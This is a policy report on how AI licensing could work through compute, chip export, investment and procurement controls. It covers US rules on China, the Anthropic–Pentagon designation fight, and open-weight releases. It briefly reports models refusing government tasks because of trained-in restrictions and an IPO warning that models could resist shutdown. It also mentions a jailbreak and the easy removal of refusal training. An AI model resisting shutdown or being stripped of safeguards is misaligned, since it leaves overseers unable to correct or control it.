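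Alongside its restrictions, China uses industrial policy to support AI companies. The Measures encourage home-grown algorithms, chips and software, and forbid companies from using advantages in data or platforms to build monopolies. Local governments treat entries in the register as achievements. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total at the time. Shanghai offers subsidies to companies that rent computing power, buy training data or pay to use another firm's model, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). The subsidy for using other firms' models makes the lighter registration route more attractive, while the one for computing power helps firms that want to train their own. A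 company with an entry or a subsidy still needs separate approval to buy advanced American chips.

The register's growth partly reflects current policy, because officials who want a large domestic industry have good reason to approve many services. If that policy changed, the CAC could slow approvals without amending the Interim Measures, which set no deadline for approval and give providers no right to be registered.

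## How access to compute can be limited to approved developers

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a government that controls the chips can influence who trains one. It can intervene when a manufacturer sells the chips, when an operator installs them in a data centre, when a developer rents time on them, or when a developer starts a large training run. The United States already restricts sales and rentals to foreign developers, especially Chinese ones. It has no such rule for American developers, although in 2024 a group of senators proposed federal review of the largest ones.

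### How much computing a model takes

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. In an hour, one chip then performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so

chip-hours needed = training compute ÷ (1.44 × 10^18)

Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, and 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the smaller model costs about $14 million to train and the larger about $139 million. Training time depends on how many chips the developer can get.

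| Chips | Time to train with 10^25 FLOP | Time to train with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A start-up with the $14 million might therefore still wait more than nine months for its model because it could get only 1,000 chips. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, several other models would have taken the lead in that time.

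The same arithmetic shows roughly whom each threshold would catch. A university group with $1 million for computing could reach about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, far below both thresholds. A start-up with $20 million could reach 1.4 × 10^25. It would be caught by a threshold of 10^25, the figure in Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill, but not by one of 10^26. These budgets cover the computing for a single successful run and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. If the rent doubled to $4 an hour, the same run would cost twice as much.

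### Chip sales

An American developer can buy AI chips at home without a licence, but a seller who wants to send advanced chips abroad applies for one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The application describes the chips and the buyer, and BIS and other agencies then approve or refuse the sale.

The United States used to refuse almost all licences to export advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for approved Chinese customers in December 2025, and in January a rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The change covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, but not Nvidia's B200, which has more than twice the H200's processing performance.

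The seller must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. Its total shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests samples before export. The buyer must screen everyone who will use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places. These rules give American developers priority and give an approved Chinese buyer some control over which other Chinese firms can use its chips.

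The Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers containing them, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues describe. Licence details are normally confidential, but on 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

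The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. Commerce approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The remaining three-quarters may include pending applications as well as refusals. The table shows how long four of the buyers would need to train a 10^26 FLOP model if they received every chip and used them all at the rate assumed above.

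| Buyer | Chips approved | Time to train with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 19 days |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 39 days |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 67 days |
| BYD | 4,000 | About two years |

Very few chips have arrived under these licences, which would otherwise put Tencent far ahead of any Chinese developer without one. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that no chips had arrived by May and that in July a Commerce official described shipments as very few. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

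All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such firms accounted for more than 30% of the approved chips, and doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risks. Commerce replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements. Neither side addressed whether Tencent or Baidu trains models carefully. An export licence depends on who the buyer is and whether American customers can spare the chips, so it is weak evidence of a developer's safety practices.

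### Data centres

A large data centre may hold tens of thousands of chips, and licensing each delivery separately would be slow. In October 2024, BIS began to approve foreign data centres in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export license exception expanded* explains that after an operator met strict physical and cybersecurity requirements, American companies could ship to it under a general authorisation.

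The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have made approved operators far more important. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Buyers in 18 allied countries could buy unlimited quantities, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could expect refusal, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Each country in between, such as India, Israel or Poland, would have had a default quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the official measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so the quota equalled about 50,000 H100s.

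Under an exception for small orders, any customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, which is enough to train a 10^25 FLOP model in under six months. The quota would mainly have held back developers who wanted to train models with much more compute than that.

Approved operators could avoid the quota. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a universal approval that let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build almost anywhere. These companies had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Companies from countries in between could apply for a national approval, which let them build in specified places up to a specified size.

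Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that a company with national approval could get more than six times its country's quota, while companies without it would race for chips within the quota. If a country had one approved operator and five unapproved ones that shared the quota equally, each of the five would get 10,000 H100s and need 289 days to train a 10^26 FLOP model, while the approved operator could install 300,000 and train it in ten days. Some of this advantage would have reflected better security, since an operator had to show that it could protect the chips to win approval. But a small operator with equally good security might still have struggled to afford the application.

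The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Published weights were exempt. BIS would usually have allowed exports to the 18 allies and refused them elsewhere, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). A developer would therefore have needed permission to send a closed model's weights to a customer in Brazil, for example.

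When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) issued the rule, it gave exporters 120 days to prepare. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS decided not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The quotas never took effect, so nobody knows how large the approved operators' advantage would have been in practice. In November 2026, BIS formally repealed most of the rule and ended its approval programme for data centres.

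### Renting computing power

A developer that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. The cloud company that owns the chips knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it usually knows much less about what the customer is training. It can also refuse service.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with malicious cyber activity, and the department could have ordered restrictions on particular accounts. American customers would only have had to show that they were American. The department does not appear to have finalized the proposal.

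Chinese developers rented chips in other countries. BIS had advised that supplying computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. The National Law Review attributes this to data centres that served Chinese customers, though smugglers probably took some of the chips to China.

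On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, a measure of computing power). A data centre that starts giving such access with chips it already owns also needs a licence. BIS decides applications case by case.

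The threshold equals 758 H100s. Running continuously for a year at the assumed rate, these chips would perform about 9.6 × 10^24 operations. A Chinese developer just below the threshold could therefore train roughly one 10^25 FLOP model a year, but would need more than ten years to train a 10^26 FLOP model. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that share workloads, so a developer that rented 700 chips from each of ten centres to train one model would probably exceed the threshold.

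Chip sellers and data centres must do much of the checking. The seller must find out how the data centre screens its customers, which must include checking who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Chinese developers can't easily avoid the rule through a middleman, because it also covers customers who rent chips to train or supply models for them, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

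Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Chinese retailers and social media companies can keep renting chips for systems that only recommend products or content, provided someone reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates content doesn't qualify.

The rule also gives American data-centre companies an advantage over local ones in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are especially likely to end up with forbidden users. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for each supply of advanced chips, but an American competitor building a data centre there doesn't need one as long as its supplier sends BIS monthly reports naming the parties, products and quantities. BIS may trust American companies more because it can punish them more easily, but even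 a scrupulous Malaysian company faces the extra cost and delay of licensing. Both companies need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese developers.

Pre-approval still applies in the United Arab Emirates, where transactions involving only certain preapproved organisations are exempt from a new licence requirement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

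Supporters see the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect America's lead in AI. But the rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese developer that rented the same chips in Virginia would not be covered. Other laws or the cloud company's own policy might still stop that developer.

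The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. As WilmerHale points out, BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, and Congress has not passed it. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has asked companies that broke that rule to report themselves. A data-centre operator that relied on the earlier advice may well drop its Chinese customers rather than argue, so the rule could reduce their access to chips even if a court later rejects part of it.

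### Individual training runs

A government could also require permission for the training run itself. The developer would declare its plans before exceeding a compute threshold, and officials could impose conditions or refuse. They could check the declaration against the cloud provider's records. Suppose a developer declared a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its provider recorded 20 million chip-hours, enough for 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The extra compute might have gone to failed experiments or to a larger model that the developer should have declared. If the developer had split the work between two providers, officials would also have to notice that both customers were the same company.

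No federal rule requires permission for a training run. Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required only reports. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced that December by Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues, proposed a new Commerce Department office to oversee advanced chips, cloud services and frontier models, and to review models before release. The bill covered general-purpose models above 10^26 operations that people in the United States could use, wherever the developer was based. It also covered models of that size built for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or cyber operations.

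The bill defined a covered data centre as one with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. A centre that size could train a 10^26 FLOP model in a month, but a developer with 30,000 chips could train the same model in a little over three months, in a data centre too small to be covered. The government could therefore have known about a model's developer when the rules didn't cover the data centre, so officials would sometimes have had no data centre operator with whom to check the developer's figures.

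The sponsors said that new requirements should not keep out new entrants. Their threshold of $139 million of computing per model would have exempted most of them. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

### Foreign rivals and domestic developers

Current American rules restrict access to compute by nationality and location. In Gregory Smith's example, a licensed data centre may train models only for licensed developers, but American law has no such rule. An American start-up that refused every safety test could still buy or rent as many chips as it could afford.

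| Measure | Whose access it would limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer identification (January 2024) | Foreign customers of American cloud providers | Apparently never made final |
| Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Buyers in most foreign countries | Never enforced, formally repealed |
| H200 licensing rule (January 2026) | Chinese buyers | In force |
| Interim rule on remote access (November 2026) | Developers from China and other embargoed countries, and buyers in five further countries | In force, open for comment |
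| Chip provisions for the defence bill | Mainly Chinese buyers and renters | Proposed |
| Senate bill on frontier models (December 2024) | American and foreign developers above 10^26 operations | Lapsed |

Congress may soon tighten the controls on China. Legislators often attach other proposals to the annual defence bill because it usually passes, and in November they circulated several on chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them, according to Lau and colleagues. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the bill.

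Licensing, unlike a ban, lets officials favour some foreign companies over others. A ban would leave no approved Chinese buyers for the chips it covered, so Tencent would lose the advantage its licence gives it over smaller Chinese developers. All of them would fall further behind American developers.

A domestic licensing system could use many of the same checks. Chip sellers and cloud companies already have to ask foreign data centres who their customers are and who owns them. Congress could limit compute to licensed American developers by requiring cloud companies to check for a licence as well. This would require a new law, because the interim rule relies on powers over exports.

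### Why limits on compute weaken

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A widely cited estimate put the improvement between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and its computing bill would fall from $139 million to $14 million even if chips became no cheaper.

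This average probably exaggerates how quickly small developers catch up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of about 7,000 rather than 22,000. Most of it came from replacing an older design with the transformer, which today's language models use, and that change helps more as models get larger. They concluded that small models had progressed much more slowly than people assumed. A regulator that lowered its threshold every year by a fixed formula might therefore catch developers whose models were still well behind the frontier.

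Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model picks up many of the stronger model's abilities. Suppose the stronger model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the new one takes 10^24. The second developer pays about $1.4 million for computing, and a threshold that counts only its own training run would not cover the new model. A company that sells access to a strong model can try to spot customers who collect answers for this purpose, but nobody can do this for a model that people run on their own computers.

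Foreign supply limits how far one government can restrict access to compute. A Chinese company that can't buy or rent American chips can design its own and have a factory elsewhere make them. The interim rule makes this harder, because chip factories now need a licence to supply certain advanced chips unless the designer is approved or authorised. Holland & Knight notes that designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption. Critics of export controls, including Nvidia, have long argued that strict limits encourage China to build its own chip industry. If they are right, the controls may hold Chinese developers back for a few years and then become much less effective.

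Epoch AI estimates that China has trailed the United States in AI by about seven months since 2023, but this doesn't show how much effect chip export controls have had. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but Chinese developers also rented chips abroad during that period.

Access to compute abroad would also weaken a domestic licence. The interim rule does not stop an American or European developer from renting chips in Malaysia. If the United States limited domestic compute to licensed developers, unlicensed ones could train abroad unless other countries adopted similar rules or Congress extended the restriction to foreign data centres.

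Officials also struggle to track chips after a sale. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling to China. They handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce did not restrict exports to the company until 23 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. The department says it followed proper procedure. Nvidia has since announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify where its chips are, which may make smuggling harder to hide.

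Weak enforcement of the restrictions benefits developers that break them. A Chinese developer that complies has to wait for a licence or use weaker chips, while one willing to use smuggled chips can keep training.

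## How unlicensed developers can be cut off from investors and customers

A licensing system could cut off an unlicensed developer's funding and sales even if its rules don't cover finance. Investors care what a developer will legally be able to sell, and business customers care whether their supplier will still be allowed to operate next year. A developer that can't raise money can't buy chips, even if no rule forbids it from buying them. Governments can also act directly by forbidding investment in a company or telling their contractors to stop buying from it.

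### How a licence changes the price of capital

Suppose a start-up needs $100 million to train a model. The company will be worth $400 million if it gets a licence, and $40 million, mostly for its staff and equipment, if it doesn't. If p is the chance of a licence, its expected value in millions of dollars is

400p + 40(1 − p)

The table shows what share of the company investors would need in return for $100 million just to break even on average. Real investors want a profit, so they would ask for more.

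| Chance of a licence | Expected value of the company | Share that investors need |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400 million | 25% |
| 95% | $382 million | 26% |
| 70% | $292 million | 34% |
| 40% | $184 million | 54% |
| 10% | $76 million | No share is enough |

A developer that officials know well might have a 95% chance of getting a licence and give investors about a quarter of the company in return for the money it needs. A newcomer with an equally good model but a 40% chance would have to give up more than half. If a developer's chance is below about 17%, the whole company is worth less than the money it needs, so it can't raise that money.

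Investors also worry that an authority might withdraw a licence later. If q is the yearly chance of permanent withdrawal and r is the return investors require, a licensed company is worth

yearly profit × (1 − q) ÷ (r + q)

A company that makes a profit of $50 million a year is worth $500 million to investors who require a 10% return, if its licence cannot be revoked. A 2% yearly chance of revocation reduces that to $408 million, and a 10% chance to $225 million. Investors would therefore read the grounds for revocation closely. New York's A3356 would have allowed revocation for any breach of the act. The Sanders–Casar bill's penalties include forfeiture and dissolution, which could leave shareholders with nothing.

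Licensing can raise the value of a developer that expects to be approved. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes a licence as "an act of exclusion" that gives its holder a legal privilege. Suppose a developer is worth $400 million before licensing, $600 million if it gets a licence and its rivals are excluded, and $40 million if it is refused. With a 70% chance of approval, its expected value rises to $432 million. The developer gains from licensing as long as its chance of approval is above about 64%.

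New York's taxi licences, called medallions, became valuable assets because the city capped their number. The price of one passed $1 million, then collapsed after Uber's drivers began carrying passengers without them. An AI licence probably could not be sold on its own, so a buyer would have to take over the company that held it. The licence's value would be just as exposed to competitors outside the licensing system.

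### American money in Chinese AI

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule has been in force since 2 January 2025. It restricts what American investors may put into Chinese companies that develop AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. For AI, much depends on training compute:

| Chinese company's AI model | What an American investor must do |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Not invest |
| More than 10^24 FLOP, trained mainly on biological sequence data | Not invest |
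| More than 10^23 FLOP but below the ban | Notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |

The rule also bans investment in AI for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, in some cases regardless of the amount of compute. Treasury can order an investor to sell a forbidden stake, and the fine can reach twice the value of the deal.

At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for renting a chip, 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, so the duty to notify covers almost any Chinese start-up that trains its own language model. The ban begins at about $14 million of compute, well below the cost of a frontier model. Passing safety tests doesn't exempt a Chinese developer from the ban, because the rule depends on nationality, compute and use.

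The rule has a large exception for publicly traded shares. An American fund can buy Alibaba shares on the stock exchange, but it can't take a private stake in a Chinese start-up that trains models as large as Alibaba's. The restriction therefore affects young companies most, though many of them can turn to Chinese investors.

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of that year's defence bill. The act extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government, and adds hypersonic and high-performance computing technology. Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations. The 2025 rule applies until they take effect.

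Some American blacklists forbid investment in a company, while others may only discourage it. Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies forbids Americans to trade shares in the companies it names. The facial-recognition company SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong when Treasury put it on the list in December 2021. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million later that month, much of it from Chinese state-backed funds. The Pentagon's separate list of companies with alleged military links, which includes Tencent and Alibaba, restricts Pentagon contracts but doesn't forbid investment. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what American suppliers can sell to a company. Investors may still avoid companies on either of these last two lists for fear that a stricter measure will follow.

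### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon's approval

American companies can lose official favour too. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could select and attack targets by itself. The company thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

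Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a private supplier holding a veto over the military. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security, or might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

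Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes.

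Hegseth's announcement could have hurt Anthropic far more than the loss of government sales. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon and is also a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that in April Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Read literally, the announcement would have made Amazon choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

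### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each statute has its own route for appeals. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one designation on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

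In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't see, change or switch off Claude once the Pentagon had it. Lin also found that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

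A month later, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, so the majority didn't need to find a hostile purpose. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped the model from performing some tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation.

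Lin found that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control had involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic couldn't alter a model already in use, which makes a sudden shutdown in battle unlikely. But Anthropic could still build a restriction into the next version. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the designation, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses.

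Every large developer trains restrictions into its models, so the Pentagon could use this argument against any of them. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who didn't think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic made a similar complaint on 13 October, when it asked for a rehearing, possibly before the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes its claim that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreigners to presumptively cover "every government contractor".

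Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing because it saw no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

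For now, Anthropic has won its challenge to one designation and lost its challenge to the other. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling against Anthropic lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but doesn't ban Claude across the federal government. Contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers, and neither ruling stops anyone from investing in Anthropic.

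Even so, the remaining designation may drive away some customers who are free to use Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology and to check carefully what they certify. A contractor could easily decide that dropping Claude altogether is cheaper than tracking which employees use it for which project.

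### What the designation cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin's court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it because they were afraid or confused about the government's actions, and that investors had raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that if all the restrictions stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in total revenue in 2026.

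That was a company's forecast in its own lawsuit, and the broadest restrictions lasted less than a month before Lin suspended them. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts third-quarter revenue alone at $16.8 billion. That was 45% more than in the previous quarter, but he considers it a slowdown and mainly blames how Anthropic's models compared with its competitors'.

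Investors weren't deterred either. According to thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand by the time it applied to sell shares to the public in October. He attributes its enormous reported loss for the first half of the year almost entirely to its rising share value, which increased the recorded cost of notes that investors can convert into shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company still warned prospective shareholders about the Pentagon.

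These totals don't show how much the designation affected Anthropic's growth, since the company might have grown faster without it. They are evidence against the fear that the dispute would cripple the company, at least under the restrictions as they stood after March. A smaller developer would have been in much greater danger. If it earned 80% of its revenue from the Pentagon and its contractors, it could have lost most of its income during the 171 days between Anthropic's lawsuit and Lin's final ruling, while also paying lawyers.

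In the defence market, the designation has much the same effect as withdrawing a licence, although Anthropic can still develop its models and sell them to the public. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's approval because it insisted on limits that it considered necessary for safety, so official approval doesn't always show that a developer is more cautious than its rivals. The government kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using that model in April.

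### Insurance and proof of funds

An authority could require developers to show that they can pay for any damage their models cause. American law already requires companies that launch rockets to carry insurance, or show that they have enough money, to cover claims of up to $500 million. The main argument for this requirement is that a company with $20 million can lose only $20 million from an accident that costs other people $1 billion, so it may take too little care. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. An insurer could also inspect developers and charge careless ones more.

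Suppose a licence required $1 billion of insurance, and the premium was 1%, or $10 million, a year. Like other fixed costs, this would burden small developers most. If insurers refused to cover AI, a developer might have to keep $1 billion in reserve instead. If it raised that money at 15% a year and earned 4% on it in the bank, the reserve would cost it $110 million a year.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could meet either condition. So could Anthropic, since $1 billion is less than 1% of the money it had on hand. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors might too, but a university laboratory, a charity or a typical start-up could not.

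Insurers would also struggle to set a fair premium, because they normally work from past losses and nobody has records of AI catastrophes. A developer they declined to insure could not get a licence, just as if officials had refused it, but would probably have no right of appeal. Large developers would have a further advantage, because they can offer their own reserves instead of insurance.

### Postponing share offerings

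A proposal made in October 2026 would postpone share offerings by AI companies until a licensing system exists. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion.

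One political argument for waiting is that officials may find it much harder to refuse a developer a licence once millions of people and their pension funds own shares in it, since a refusal would reduce their savings. Waiting would also let shareholders know the rules before they bought. The withdrawal formula above suggests how much that knowledge could be worth.

A delay would also keep useful information from the public, because a company has to disclose its finances and risks when it sells shares publicly. In its filing, Anthropic warns that its models could resist being shut down, and that new ones might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate properly. A private company can usually keep such assessments to itself.

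The delay would affect some competitors more than others. Google, Microsoft and Meta are already on the stock market, and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, has held a record $75 billion share offering. Anthropic would have to rely on its revenue, loans and private investors to meet commitments for computing power that thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion, about six times the money it had on hand. A small start-up years away from selling shares would be little affected at first, but its early investors might pay less for their stakes if they didn't know when they could sell them.

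### Which restrictions are in force

| Measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury outbound investment rule | American investment in Chinese AI | In force |
| 2025 outbound investment act | Investment in more countries and technologies | Enacted, with new regulations due by March 2027 |
| Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies | American trading in the listed companies' shares | In force |
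| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Any business between Anthropic and military contractors | Struck down |
| Designation under the 2018 procurement act | Use of Claude in Pentagon work | In force, with a rehearing request last reported as pending |
| Insurance or proof of funds for an AI licence | Licences for developers that can't cover possible damage | Not a federal requirement |
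| Delay to share offerings | Share sales by AI companies | Proposed |

No government appears to bar investment in a domestic developer because it lacks an AI licence. The United States has no general AI licence, and Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully create one without authority from Congress. China's Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public and don't forbid investment in a Chinese developer whose service isn't on the register. A Chinese start-up can therefore raise money while it waits to be registered, but its investors take the risk that it never will be.

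## Why open-weight releases fit badly into licensing

Licensing gives officials leverage over a developer through what the developer controls, such as its product, customers and chips. Many common licence conditions assume that a developer keeps control of its model, but an open-weight developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

### Which licence conditions survive publication

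A licence might require a developer to monitor its users. A company that sells access to a closed model receives every request, so it can look for signs of misuse and close suspicious accounts. An open-weight developer can do this for customers of its own service, but it can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists monitoring, classifiers and user bans among the controls that a developer can no longer apply everywhere once the weights are public.

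The developer of an open-weight model can only partly respond to an incident. Suppose a researcher finds that a model will write working ransomware when a request begins in a certain way. The developer can investigate, warn the public and publish a corrected version, but it can't install the correction on existing copies, and an attacker would keep the old one. When Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the Fable 5 jailbreak, it could apply the classifier to every user because every request passed through systems it controlled.

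A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, it could have taken down its own download page and asked other websites to take down theirs, but it could not have switched the model off as it did in June.

Developers also have little control over how others modify their models. They can forbid some changes in the copyright licence and sue a company that ignores it, but this is unlikely to deter a criminal. Many developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily.

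An open-weight developer can meet most conditions that apply before release. It can test for dangerous abilities, hire an outside auditor, describe its training data and protect the weights from theft until release. The guest essay in AI Frontiers opposes licensing but would, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations, share the findings with government testers and write down their reasons for releasing a model.

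### Bans, impossible conditions and expensive ones

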